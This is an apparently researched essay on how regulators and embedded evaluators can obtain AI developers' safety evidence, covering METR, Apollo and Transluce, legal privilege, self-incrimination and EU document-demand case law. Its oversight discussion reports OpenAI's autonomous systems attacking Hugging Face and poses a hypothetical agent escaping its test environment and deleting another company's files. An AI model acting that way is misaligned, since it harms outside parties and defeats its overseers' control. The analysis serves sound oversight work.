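METR's work at Anthropic shows how much redaction can remove. A METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team reviewed data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method.

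METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, so outside readers had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted and to describe in general terms what was missing. Later reports may contain more, because most of the 11 weeks came before Anthropic announced employee-like access.

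A bank examiner's report is even less visible to the public, but it goes in full to an agency that can order the bank to change. METR reports to no such agency. If its staff saw something alarming that Anthropic then redacted, they could tell the public that something was missing, but they could not require Anthropic to act on what they had seen. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce is closer to bank examination, because the unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is still part of the organisation under review.

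Access to staff differs too. Bank examiners can question a bank's officers under oath, and an officer who refuses to answer takes a legal risk. At OpenAI, Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees the company has approved in advance. If another employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They also cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

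Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definite finding. A bank examiner who got less than they asked for could issue a subpoena.

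The evaluators' independence is another weak point. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This objection is the most serious, because METR could hire more people or adopt stricter rules on conflicts, but it can't give itself a legal right to stay. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, and Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot. Bank examiners have similar problems, which is why Congress restricted the jobs they can take next.

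### The case for voluntary access

The companies and their evaluators have a good argument that access during development matters more than the formal source of authority. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested a model only shortly before its release. Some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that the problem arose too early in development for tests of the finished model to have caught it. An evaluator already inside the company might have caught it.

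Voluntary arrangements can also start quickly. Anthropic admitted METR's team about a month after Amodei's proposal, whereas legislators would have needed to define the access, create an agency and find people able to interpret the results. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Legislators could learn from a few pilots which records matter before they write a law. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, which could ease the shortage of evaluators. However, Accenture may be less willing to criticise Anthropic while sharing such a large project with it.

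Some evidence suggests that invited evaluators will disagree with their hosts in public. METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research and agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models it covered were low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also said the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's terms have also improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the company's internal report when they wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions to that review and later gave up the veto for the embedded team.

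These evaluators are freer to publish their findings than bank examiners, whose disagreements with a bank usually stay secret. One reason for that secrecy is the fear of bank runs, which does not apply to AI developers, though they have other reasons for secrecy, such as keeping dangerous information from criminals. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators can't simply verify a developer's safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If she is right, other researchers need to see the evidence to develop such methods, and an AI regulator that copied bank examiners' secrecy rules in full would make that harder.

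## What may be withheld: legal privilege and self-incrimination

A company can usually withhold its confidential communications with lawyers from a regulator, and a person required to answer questions has some protection against self-incrimination. Judges have set the limits of both rights mainly in cases about tax, fraud, accidents and cartels. Few of those cases involved AI, but the same limits would determine much of what an AI developer could withhold.

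### Sports Direct's 40 documents

The leading British case on privilege and regulators arose when the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, investigated Grant Thornton, the former auditor of the retailer Sports Direct. Grant Thornton had approved a deal between Sports Direct and the elder brother of Mike Ashley, the retailer's owner. Regulations from 2016 let the FRC demand information from an audited company as well as from its auditor. Sports Direct handed over about 2,000 documents but withheld 40 as privileged, according to Sharp's *Retailer Sports Direct Has Lost Its Lengthy Legal Argument* (2020).

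The FRC accepted that the 40 documents contained material that privilege would ordinarily protect. It argued that giving them to a regulator would not infringe the privilege, because the FRC was investigating the auditor and would keep the documents confidential. It relied on *Parry-Jones v Law Society*, a 1969 case in which a solicitor had to show his clients' files to his professional body. In September 2018 the High Court agreed, and held that the same reasoning applied whether the auditor or its client supplied the documents (Financial Reporting Council, 2018).

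The Court of Appeal reversed that part of the decision in February 2020. Under the 2016 regulations, nobody had to give the FRC anything they could withhold from the High Court because of privilege. Lady Justice Rose reasoned that Parliament would not have worded them this way if it had wanted a general exception for regulators, according to Legal Futures' *No special rules allowing regulators to override LPP*. She also found no support in earlier cases for treating some infringements as merely technical and therefore easier to justify. According to Mondaq's *UK Court of Appeal finds that privilege affords protection against regulators requests*, the only two remaining exceptions are that privilege does not cover communications with a lawyer for a criminal purpose and that a statute can remove it.

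The FRC did win on attachments. Some of the withheld emails had older documents attached, and Sports Direct argued that it could withhold the fact that it had sent them to its lawyers. The court disagreed, holding that a document that was not privileged when it was written does not become privileged when it is emailed to a lawyer. The company therefore had to supply the attachments even where it could withhold the emails. An AI developer likewise could not make a test log privileged by forwarding it to its legal department.

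The decision can make it harder for people under investigation to defend themselves. Lidbetter, Zar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Important decision on privilege in a regulatory context* that an auditor may hold a client's privileged document that would help its own defence, but cannot show it to the regulator without the client's consent. An outside evaluator could face the same problem if an AI developer had shared its lawyers' advice with it.

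### When a statute overrides privilege

The Court of Appeal was applying a principle from a tax case. In the 1990s the bank Morgan Grenfell marketed a tax avoidance scheme, and a tax inspector served a notice demanding documents that included legal advice about it. The relevant subsection of the statute behind the notice did not mention privilege, but in *R (Morgan Grenfell & Company Ltd) v Special Commissioner of Income Tax* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the bank could withhold the advice.

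The judges treated privilege as a fundamental right. Parliament can override it only in express words or by necessary implication, meaning that the statute could not sensibly work otherwise. The tax authority argued that because the same statute expressly protected privileged documents held by lawyers, Parliament must have meant to leave taxpayers' copies unprotected. The judges thought this irrational, according to Taxation's *Client's privilege* (2002), because the lawyer and the client may hold copies of the same letter and the privilege belongs to the client in either case.

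A British AI law that simply required developers to supply "all relevant information" would leave legal privilege intact. Some statutes protect it expressly anyway, as section 20(8) of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 does. A legislator who wanted a regulator to read lawyers' advice would have to write that into the law and defend it in Parliament.

### What makes a report privileged

English law has two kinds of legal professional privilege. Legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made to give or get legal advice. Litigation privilege also covers communications with other people, such as witnesses and experts, but only if adversarial litigation is under way or reasonably contemplated and the communication is made for the sole or dominant purpose of that litigation.

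The dominant purpose test comes from *Waugh v British Railways Board*, a 1979 House of Lords decision. After a railway accident killed a man, the board's officers wrote a report on the cause, which the board withheld from his widow when she sued. The board wrote such reports after every accident, whether or not it expected a lawsuit. This report's two purposes, improving railway safety and preparing for litigation, were equally important. Litigation was therefore not the dominant purpose, and the board had to disclose the report.

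The same test decided the last round of the Sports Direct case. In October 2020 the High Court ruled that litigation privilege did not cover three reports the accountants Deloitte had written for the company, because it found that Deloitte had written them to recommend a new tax arrangement, even if a dispute with the tax authorities might follow.

Legal advice privilege doesn't require litigation, but it covers fewer people, and it can be hard to tell who within a company counts as the lawyer's client. After the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) collapsed in 1991, the Bank of England appointed three officials to deal with a government inquiry into how it had supervised BCCI. The officials instructed the law firm Freshfields. Other Bank employees wrote documents for the lawyers to use, and when BCCI's liquidators and creditors sued, the Bank claimed privilege over those documents.

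The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in *Three Rivers (No 5)* (2003). Only the three officials were responsible for seeking and receiving legal advice, so the court treated everyone else at the Bank as an outsider. Litigation privilege did not apply because the inquiry was investigative rather than adversarial. An AI developer's safety engineers would usually be in the same position as the Bank's other staff. If the company's lawyers interviewed them to find out why a test had failed, legal advice privilege would not normally cover what the engineers said.

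American law gives companies broader privilege. In *Upjohn Co v United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court extended privilege to what employees at any level tell the company's lawyers so that the company can get legal advice. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so an opponent may still ask an engineer what happened during a test.

A company can't extend legal advice privilege to ordinary business emails by copying in a lawyer. In a 2020 case between the airline Jet2.com and Britain's aviation regulator, the Court of Appeal held that this privilege covers a communication only if its dominant purpose is to get or give legal advice. An email asking six managers and a lawyer whether a model is ready for release would probably fail that test.

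### The ENRC investigation

In December 2010, a whistle-blower emailed the mining company Eurasian Natural Resources Corporation (ENRC), alleging corruption at its subsidiary in Kazakhstan. ENRC hired outside lawyers, led by Neil Gerrard, to investigate, and forensic accountants to examine its books. The lawyers took notes of about 184 interviews, including some with current and former employees. In August 2011, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) wrote to ENRC about the allegations and encouraged it to consider reporting any wrongdoing itself.

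ENRC met the SFO repeatedly and promised to be full and frank, but never handed over the interview notes. The SFO opened a criminal investigation in 2013 and asked a court to rule that the notes and the accountants' papers were not privileged. The High Court largely agreed in 2017. It thought ENRC could not yet have expected a prosecution, and that the company's main aim had been to find out what had happened and fix its governance.

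In *SFO v. ENRC* (2018), the Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion. ENRC's head of compliance had predicted an SFO raid in April 2011, and its lawyers had advised that month that criminal proceedings were in reasonable contemplation. The court did not think that uncertainty about the facts ruled out a real prospect of prosecution, because a large company often can't know whether it has committed an offence until it investigates. It also held that standards of "compliance" and "governance" are enforced largely through the criminal law. Once prosecutors threaten a company, preparing its defence can include investigating the allegations and working to avoid or settle a case.

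The judges distinguished *Waugh* because the railway board had a separate policy of investigating every accident. They also made clear that only litigation privilege protected the interview notes, since *Three Rivers (No 5)* prevented legal advice privilege from covering them. The judges thought that rule put large companies at a disadvantage and differed from the law in other common-law countries, but only the Supreme Court could change it.

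The ruling gives a company's lawyers considerable influence over what it can later withhold. ENRC had asked Gerrard how to take "all possible practical steps" to keep the investigation privileged, and he advised in reply that legal proceedings were in contemplation. The Court of Appeal accepted that he may have wanted to create a situation where privilege applied, but found enough other evidence that a prosecution was likely. In 2022 the High Court found that Gerrard had leaked confidential information about his client ENRC. That is a reason to be wary of relying on a lawyer's account of how serious a threat of prosecution was.

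A company that investigates too early may not get litigation privilege. In a health and safety prosecution that the ENRC judges discussed, Paul Jukes had signed a statement soon after a fatal industrial accident, accepting that he was responsible for his company's health and safety. The Court of Appeal held that litigation privilege did not cover the statement because nobody was contemplating criminal proceedings when he signed it. Even if it had, the privilege would have belonged to the company, which had not claimed it, so Jukes could not have relied on it.

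### Two reports about one AI incident

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test environment and deletes files on another company's computers. The logs of the incident existed before anyone called a lawyer, so a British regulator with a suitable information power could obtain them. The developer's policy requires engineers to review every such incident in writing so that they can fix the cause. That review resembles the railway report, so it would probably not be privileged even if the engineers expected the other company to sue.

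A week later the other company threatens legal action. The developer's outside lawyers interview the same engineers and commission an expert to test the agent again, mainly to prepare a defence. The interview notes and the expert's report would probably be privileged. A regulator could still question the engineers if it had the power to compel interviews, and run its own tests if it had access to the model.

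The difficult case is a developer that abolishes its routine reviews and leaves every investigation to lawyers. It might then argue, as ENRC did, that finding the cause was part of its defence. That argument would be weak before litigation was a real prospect but could succeed afterwards. A law requiring a safety report after every serious incident would make the argument much harder to sustain, because each report would have a purpose separate from the developer's defence. The regulator would have that report even if it never saw the lawyers' account.

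### The narrower European rule

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, does not have to follow national rules on privilege in its own investigations. It follows separate EU rules, which date from a 1982 case about the metals company AM&S. The Court of Justice decided in that case that written communications with a lawyer are confidential if they concern the client's rights of defence and the lawyer is independent (not employed by the client) and entitled to practise in a member state.

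The court confirmed in *Akzo Nobel Chemicals & Akcros Chemicals v Commission & Ors* (2010) that privilege does not cover communications with in-house lawyers. In February 2003, Commission officials had inspected the companies' premises near Manchester. The companies objected to officials copying several documents, including two emails between a general manager and an in-house lawyer who belonged to the Dutch bar. His contract required the company to respect his professional independence. The leader of the inspection looked at the emails, decided they were clearly not privileged and put copies on the file.

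The companies argued that lawyers subject to professional discipline are independent, whoever employs them. The court disagreed, reasoning that an employed lawyer cannot ignore the employer's commercial strategy and is less able to deal with conflicts between professional duties and the employer's aims. This lawyer was also the group's competition law coordinator, which brought him closer to its business decisions. As a fallback, the companies argued that attitudes had changed since 1982, but the court found no clear trend among the member states towards protecting in-house advice.

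The Commission said it had not relied on the two emails when it fined the companies in 2009. The court still considered the dispute worth deciding, because any breach of privilege happens when an official takes the document, even if the Commission never uses it. To avoid such breaches, officials can put a disputed document in a sealed envelope until the dispute is settled.

The EU rule on preparatory documents is also strict. In the 2007 Akzo judgment, the lower EU court, now called the General Court, accepted that a company's internal working papers may be privileged even if it never sends them to its lawyer. But the company must have written them exclusively to seek advice from an outside lawyer for its defence. In English law the legal purpose need only be the dominant one, so a safety review with a secondary engineering purpose could be privileged there but not under EU law.

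Later cases have extended EU privilege to more kinds of legal advice. In December 2022 the Court of Justice extended protection from advice for a client's defence to legal advice in general, according to Baker McKenzie's *European Union Competition Investigations*. In 2024, in a case about a Luxembourg law firm and the tax authorities, the court held that this protection covers a lawyer's advice in any area of law. Neither case extended privilege to advice from in-house lawyers. The Commission may not have fully accepted the wider rule, as its November 2025 policy brief still refers to communications "for the purposes of the client's rights of defence", wording that Van Bael & Bellis (2025) criticise as restrictive.

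The same brief, written by Commission officials, rejected calls to protect in-house advice on the grounds that doing so might delay and harm competition investigations, according to HSF Kramer's *No change for in house lawyers EU legal privilege status* (2025). The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents in-house lawyers, replies that the number of member states recognising such privilege has more than doubled in 15 years (Law Society of Ireland's *GCs to defend legal privilege before CJEU* (2026)). But Mason Hayes & Curran's *New commentary on EU legal professional privilege* counts only five member states where national law can protect in-house advice, well short of the majority that the court looked for in 2010.

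### What Broadcom's case means for American developers

The American chipmaker Broadcom tested the European rule in 2026. The Commission was investigating whether Broadcom had abused a dominant position by changing how it licensed software from VMware, which it bought in 2023, and demanded documents that included advice from Broadcom's American in-house lawyers. Broadcom asked the General Court to suspend the demand, arguing that the documents were in the United States and were privileged under American law.

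The court refused the suspension on 3 August. It held that EU law decides what is privileged in a Commission investigation, and that the Commission may demand documents stored abroad from companies that do business in the EU. According to Paul, Weiss' *A Judicial Reminder That U.S. In-house Legal Advice Is Disclosable* (2026), the court also worried that a suspension would encourage other companies to delay requests by challenging them. This was an interim order, and Broadcom's main challenge was still undecided when Macfarlanes wrote about it.

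Broadcom also feared that giving the documents to the Commission would make it lose privilege in the United States, where customers might sue. The court was not persuaded, because American law generally does not treat disclosure compelled by a foreign regulator as a waiver. A company that answers a simple request, which it may lawfully ignore, is therefore more exposed to the argument that it gave up its privilege voluntarily. Section 1828(x) of Title 12 protects US banks from this problem when they deal with their own regulators, but AI developers have no equivalent statute.

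It is less certain whether EU law protects advice from American law firms. CILC's *U.S. Company Cannot Rely on U.S. Attorney-Client Privilege Rules* says it does not. Paul, Weiss are more cautious, noting that nobody has tested the requirement that the lawyer be qualified in a member state. Their view is stronger, because the Commission removed outside lawyers' advice from its request to Broadcom, citing "considerations of international comity", so the court did not have to decide the question. A company would still be unwise to rely on the Commission doing the same again.

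If the competition rules applied to AI developers, a British regulator and the Commission would be able to obtain different parts of the same file:

| Document | British regulator | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Test log emailed to a lawyer | Can obtain | Can obtain |
| Routine review of an incident | Can obtain | Can obtain |
| In-house lawyer's legal advice | Normally cannot obtain | Can obtain |
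| Advice from an American law firm | Normally cannot obtain | Untested |
| Advice from an outside lawyer qualified in the EU | Normally cannot obtain | Normally cannot obtain |

The third row would matter most to an American developer. The developer's in-house lawyers are likely to see safety results before a release and to write down what those results mean for the company. If one of them sent an email warning that a model appeared to exceed a danger threshold, the email might be privileged in California, but the Commission could demand it.

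No court has decided whether these rules apply under the EU AI Act, so we can only infer that they do. Article 91, which gives the Commission its power to request information from AI providers, does not mention legal privilege. The 2022 and 2024 cases concerned tax, but they rested on a general right to confidential communications in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so a developer could rely on them outside competition law. The reasons for excluding in-house lawyers concern their employment and would apply equally at an AI company. Mason Hayes & Curran advise businesses to assume that in-house advice may be unprotected under any EU regulatory regime, which seems sensible.

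### Privilege disputes in AI cases

In November 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about its deletion of two datasets of pirated books. Authors suing the company for copyright infringement wanted to know why it had deleted the datasets. OpenAI claimed privilege over messages in Slack channels that included its lawyers. Wang read the messages and found that most neither sought nor gave legal advice. OpenAI disputed the ruling.

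In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in the same city, ruled that a man accused of fraud could not claim privilege over documents he had prepared with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer and the man had not used it on his lawyers' instructions. On that reasoning, an engineer who asks a chatbot whether a failed safety test could get the company into trouble may create a record that others can demand. Both rulings came from ordinary litigation rather than a regulator's demand for safety evidence, but staff at AI companies routinely use Slack and chatbots at work.

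### Whether privilege hides safety findings

Critics of privilege worry that a company can send its most damaging findings through lawyers and show the regulator only the rest. Law firms advise clients to organise their work with privilege in mind. CILC, for example, recommends that independent EU-qualified lawyers do the substantive legal analysis, while in-house lawyers frame the question and pass on the answer. Privilege can frustrate investigators, as when ENRC spent well over a year promising the SFO openness while withholding its interviews.

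Defenders of privilege reply that without it the withheld documents might not exist, because the company would never have sought the advice or investigated. In a later stage of the *Three Rivers* litigation, Lord Scott argued that some clients will not be candid with their lawyers unless they are certain that nobody else will learn what they said. He accepted that, as a result, courts would sometimes have to decide cases without relevant evidence. The ENRC judges applied the same reasoning to internal investigations. If a prosecutor could demand whatever a company discovered about itself, they wrote, "the temptation might well be not to investigate at all".

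This reply is persuasive about legal advice but less so about engineering. A developer has to test its models to build them, whether or not a lawyer will see the results, and those results are not privileged. The regulator's main loss is likely to be the frank explanation that engineers gave the lawyers of what the results meant. A regulator that can compel interviews may be able to get much of that explanation from the engineers, though perhaps months later and in more guarded language.

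Regulators can also reward companies for giving up privilege. When an English court considers a deferred prosecution agreement, it looks at whether the company was willing to waive privilege over its internal investigation. The judges in the ENRC case said that ENRC's failure to keep its promises would have counted against it if it had asked for such an agreement. The reward works only on a company that otherwise expects to be punished, so it would do little to get evidence from a developer not suspected of an offence.

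### Ernest Saunders and the Guinness inquiry

Compelled interviews raise the separate problem of self-incrimination, and the most important European judgment on it came from a British takeover.

In 1986 the brewer Guinness bid for the whisky company Distillers, offering its own shares as part of the price. Guinness secretly arranged for supporters to buy its shares and promised to cover their losses, which kept the share price up and made the bid more attractive. Inspectors from the Department of Trade and Industry interviewed Ernest Saunders, the chief executive, nine times in 1987. He had to answer, because a court could punish refusal as contempt, with up to two years in prison.

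At Saunders's trial in 1990, prosecutors read transcripts of the interviews to the jury over three days. The jury convicted him of conspiracy, false accounting and theft, and the judge sentenced him to five years in prison, which the Court of Appeal later halved. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in December 1996, by 16 votes to 4, that the use of the transcripts had made his trial unfair.

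The British government argued that many of the answers were not incriminating. The Strasbourg court held that this did not matter, because prosecutors can use even an innocent-sounding answer to contradict a defendant's later evidence. It also rejected the argument that complex corporate fraud justified an exception. But it did not object to the inspectors' compulsory questioning itself, and it held that the right against self-incrimination does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood samples or documents seized under a warrant.

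Inspectors could therefore still make people answer questions, provided that prosecutors didn't use the answers against them. Saunders won his case at the European Court of Human Rights, but in 2002 the House of Lords refused to overturn his conviction and those of three other men.

### Section 174 and its gaps

Parliament amended several older statutes in 1999 in response to the judgment, and put a similar rule into section 174 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Prosecutors generally may not refer to a statement that an investigator required, or ask questions about it, in a criminal case against the person who made it. The same applies when the regulator seeks a penalty for market abuse. Section 20(7) of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act had given people questioned by workplace inspectors comparable protection since 1974.

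A witness who raises the statement in court can lose the protection of section 174, because prosecutors may then refer to it too. The protection also does not apply to certain offences of giving false information, since otherwise nobody could prosecute a witness for lying in the interview. Outside market abuse cases, the regulator can use compelled answers in its own disciplinary proceedings, so a banker who avoids prison might still lose the right to work in finance.

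Section 174 also doesn't address evidence that investigators find by following up an answer. If a trader admits to keeping a second phone, prosecutors can't quote the admission, but they may be able to use the messages on the phone. Judges can exclude evidence that would make a trial unfair, but a witness can't know during the interview whether they will.

### Companies must answer, but individuals may stay silent

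EU law gives companies much less protection against self-incrimination than it gives people. Under *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a company must supply facts and documents, however damaging, but need not admit an infringement. The Commission had sent questions to a French chemicals company during an investigation of plastics producers. The Court of Justice reasoned that the Commission had to prove an infringement, and struck out questions that in effect asked the company to confess to taking part in agreements on prices and quotas.

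If the same rule governs the AI Act, a developer would have to answer questions such as "What were the results of every test for deception before release?" It could probably refuse to answer "Why did you break your duty to assess this risk?" A careful official could avoid such a refusal by asking what the developer did to assess the risk, when it did so and who decided that this was enough.

Individuals can refuse more than companies can. In 2012 the Italian financial regulator, Consob, fined a man known in court papers as DB for insider dealing, and a further €50,000 for failing to cooperate. He had postponed an interview several times and declined to answer questions when he attended. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a person may stay silent if the answers could establish their liability for a crime, or for an administrative offence with penalties severe enough to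 count as criminal. The right covers factual questions as well as direct requests for a confession, and the court refused to apply its case law on companies to individuals.

The right does not excuse every failure to cooperate, and DB could not use it to justify refusing to attend the interview or delaying it. It protects people only from incriminating themselves, so it would not allow an AI engineer to stay silent just to spare an employer a fine. Under the AI Act, the Commission fines the provider of the model, and an engineer with no personal liability at stake would have little basis for refusing to answer.

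### The American rule and compelled answers from abroad

American law distinguishes even more sharply between people and companies. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them, but companies have no such right. The Supreme Court held in *Braswell v United States* (1988) that an employee who keeps a company's records cannot withhold them because they would incriminate the employee personally. If the employee is prosecuted, however, prosecutors may not tell the jury that the employee handed the records over.

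The government can compel an employee to testify by granting immunity. American immunity protects the witness more than section 174 does, because prosecutors may not use the testimony or any evidence derived from it, and they must prove that their evidence came from an independent source.

The difference between the two systems has already caused a US prosecution to fail. Britain's FCA compelled two former Rabobank traders, Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, to answer questions about the rigging of Libor, a benchmark interest rate. It then showed their answers to a third trader, who later became an important prosecution witness in New York. A jury convicted both men, but a US appeals court threw out the convictions in 2017 because the government could not show that the witness's evidence was unaffected by the compelled answers. If a British or European regulator compelled an American AI engineer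 to explain a safety failure, it would need to control who read the transcript, because American prosecutors might be unable to use a witness who had seen it.

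## European Commission demands for company documents before the AI Act

The procedure that the European Commission now uses to demand information from AI developers comes from competition law. Since May 2004 its officials have demanded information from companies under Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, usually because they suspected a cartel or an abuse of market power. The EU copied the main features of that article into the Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on online platforms, before it regulated AI. Companies have challenged these demands in court many times, and the judgments show the limits of the Commission's power.

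### Simple requests and decisions

Article 18 lets the Commission choose between a simple request and a formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request or answer only part of it, but the Commission can fine it up to 1% of turnover for an incorrect answer. According to Better Regulation, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the penalties for a misleading answer. A company must obey a decision, and the Commission can also fine it up to the same amount for a late or incomplete answer. The decision must tell the company that it can challenge the demand in court.

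If the company still refuses, the Commission can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, according to Better Regulation's *Article 24 Periodic penalty payments*. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, would face a one-off fine of up to €365 million and a daily penalty of up to €5 million. After a year of refusal, the daily penalties could total five times the largest possible fine. The Commission can reduce that total once the company complies, so the company has a reason to answer even after a long delay.

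### The cement makers' questionnaire

The Commission's best-known defeat concerned a 94-page questionnaire, as described in Willkie's *The Court of Justice annuls a request for information* (2016). The Commission suspected HeidelbergCement and other manufacturers of restricting imports, sharing markets and coordinating prices, so in March 2011 it ordered them to answer the questionnaire. The questions covered 12 member states and ten years, according to Competition Policy International (2016).

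The General Court upheld the demand in 2014, reasoning that the Commission could ask for anything it reasonably expected to help it decide whether the companies had broken the rules. The Court of Justice annulled the demand in *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016) because the Commission had not explained its suspicions clearly enough. Companies and courts need that explanation to judge whether the questions relate to the suspected infringement. The judges might have accepted a vague explanation at the start of an investigation, but the Commission had been investigating for more than two years when it made the demand and could have been more precise.

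Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's cement judgments* (2016) points out that the judges did not directly criticise the size of the questionnaire. The Commission could probably have sent much the same questions with a better covering explanation. Winning also did little for the companies, because the judgment came five years after the demand, when the Commission had already dropped the case for lack of conclusive evidence.

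### Meta's search terms

A company that receives a demand for "all documents about" a subject decides for itself which documents qualify. The Commission faced this problem with Facebook, now Meta, after the British Parliament published some of the company's leaked internal documents. In March 2019 the Commission demanded further documents by category, and the company supplied only a few, according to the case summary *T-451/20* (2026).

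In November 2019 the Commission changed its method and ordered Meta (then Facebook) to search the files of 58 employees for particular words and hand over whatever the search found. After six months of negotiation it replaced that order with new ones, which changed the search terms and covered only three managers. The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023) reports that the company risked a penalty of €8 million a day if it refused.

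Search terms let the regulator, rather than the company, decide which documents are relevant, but they also catch a lot of irrelevant material. Some of the terms in the Commission's orders to Meta were very common phrases, such as "big question", "for free" and "shut down". In July 2020 Meta asked the General Court to annul the orders, arguing that they would capture private documents unrelated to the investigation, but it still handed over almost a million documents the following month.

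In October 2020 the court's president refused to suspend the orders for the duration of the case but required a special procedure for sensitive personal documents unrelated to the business, such as messages about somebody's health. Meta would put these in a virtual data room, a secure online store, where a small number of Commission officials could read them with an equal number of Meta's lawyers present. The lawyers could object before the officials added any document to the case file.

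The General Court dismissed Meta's case in May 2023 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The action brought by Meta Platforms Ireland*, 2023). It held that the Commission did not have to justify each search term separately in its order, as long as officials could reasonably suppose that the results might help them. The court also reviewed only the terms that Meta had specifically challenged, so a company that objects to a whole list has to explain what is wrong with each term. A successful objection would remove only that term from the order.

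Meta appealed, arguing that the court should have assessed whether the demand as a whole was necessary, and that documents mixing business with personal information also needed a filter (EUR-Lex, *Case C-496/23 P*, 2024). In February 2026 Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, an independent adviser to the judges, recommended dismissing the appeal. He thought that the number of irrelevant documents could not by itself make a demand unnecessary (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta*, 2026). His opinion doesn't bind the judges, but they usually follow such advice (Foo, *EU court adviser rejects Meta's fight against EU antitrust demands*, 2026).

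Meta's privacy complaint was reasonable, and the data room was a sensible answer to the most serious part of it. But the Commission had tried the less intrusive method first and received very little. A regulator looking for doubts about an AI safety test would face the same choice, since engineers are more likely to have expressed those doubts in scattered messages than in a document whose title mentions them.

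### Qualcomm and the threat of a daily penalty

The Commission suspected the American chipmaker Qualcomm of selling some chips below cost to drive out a smaller rival, Icera. In March 2017, well after formally setting out its objections, the Commission ordered Qualcomm to supply more data on its prices and costs. It threatened a penalty of €580,000 per day of delay.

Qualcomm supplied answers while challenging the order in court. It objected that the Commission was making it do the investigators' work, because its staff had to compile data that did not exist in the requested form. The General Court rejected the challenge in 2019, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in January 2021. Companies have a duty to cooperate actively, which can include extracting figures from their systems and arranging them in the format officials need. This duty matters for AI developers because outsiders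 may struggle to interpret their raw test results until someone has organized them.

As in Meta's case, the threat of a penalty seems to have been enough to make the company answer while its challenge was pending.

### Fines for false answers and deleted messages

Most of the large fines for false information come from merger control, which has its own version of Article 18 and the same 1% limit. When Facebook sought the Commission's approval to buy WhatsApp in 2014, Facebook said it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it would begin linking its users' phone numbers with Facebook accounts. The Commission found that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this, and in May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million.

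The approval stood because the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts. The fine was less than 1% of the price of about $19 billion that Facebook had announced for WhatsApp. A company that expected a truthful answer to block a merger might risk a fine of that size.

The Commission fined General Electric €52 million in April 2019 for a false statement it made while seeking approval to buy LM Wind, a maker of turbine blades. General Electric had said it was not developing an offshore turbine more powerful than its existing one, but it was already offering customers a much larger turbine. After the Commission heard about this from another company, General Electric withdrew its application and submitted a corrected one. The false statement could also have distorted the Commission's review of a merger between two of General Electric's competitors.

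In both cases the Commission learned the truth from either a public change to a product or a tip from someone in the market. Outsiders are much less likely to notice a false statement about an AI developer's internal tests, because no customer or competitor would have seen the results. An AI regulator would therefore have more need to check a developer's answers against the developer's own logs.

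Fines under Article 18 itself can be much smaller. In September 2025 the Commission fined Eurofield, a French maker of artificial turf, and its former parent company a total of €172,000 for giving an incomplete answer during an investigation. The maximum fine is a percentage of turnover, so it is lower for companies with lower turnover.

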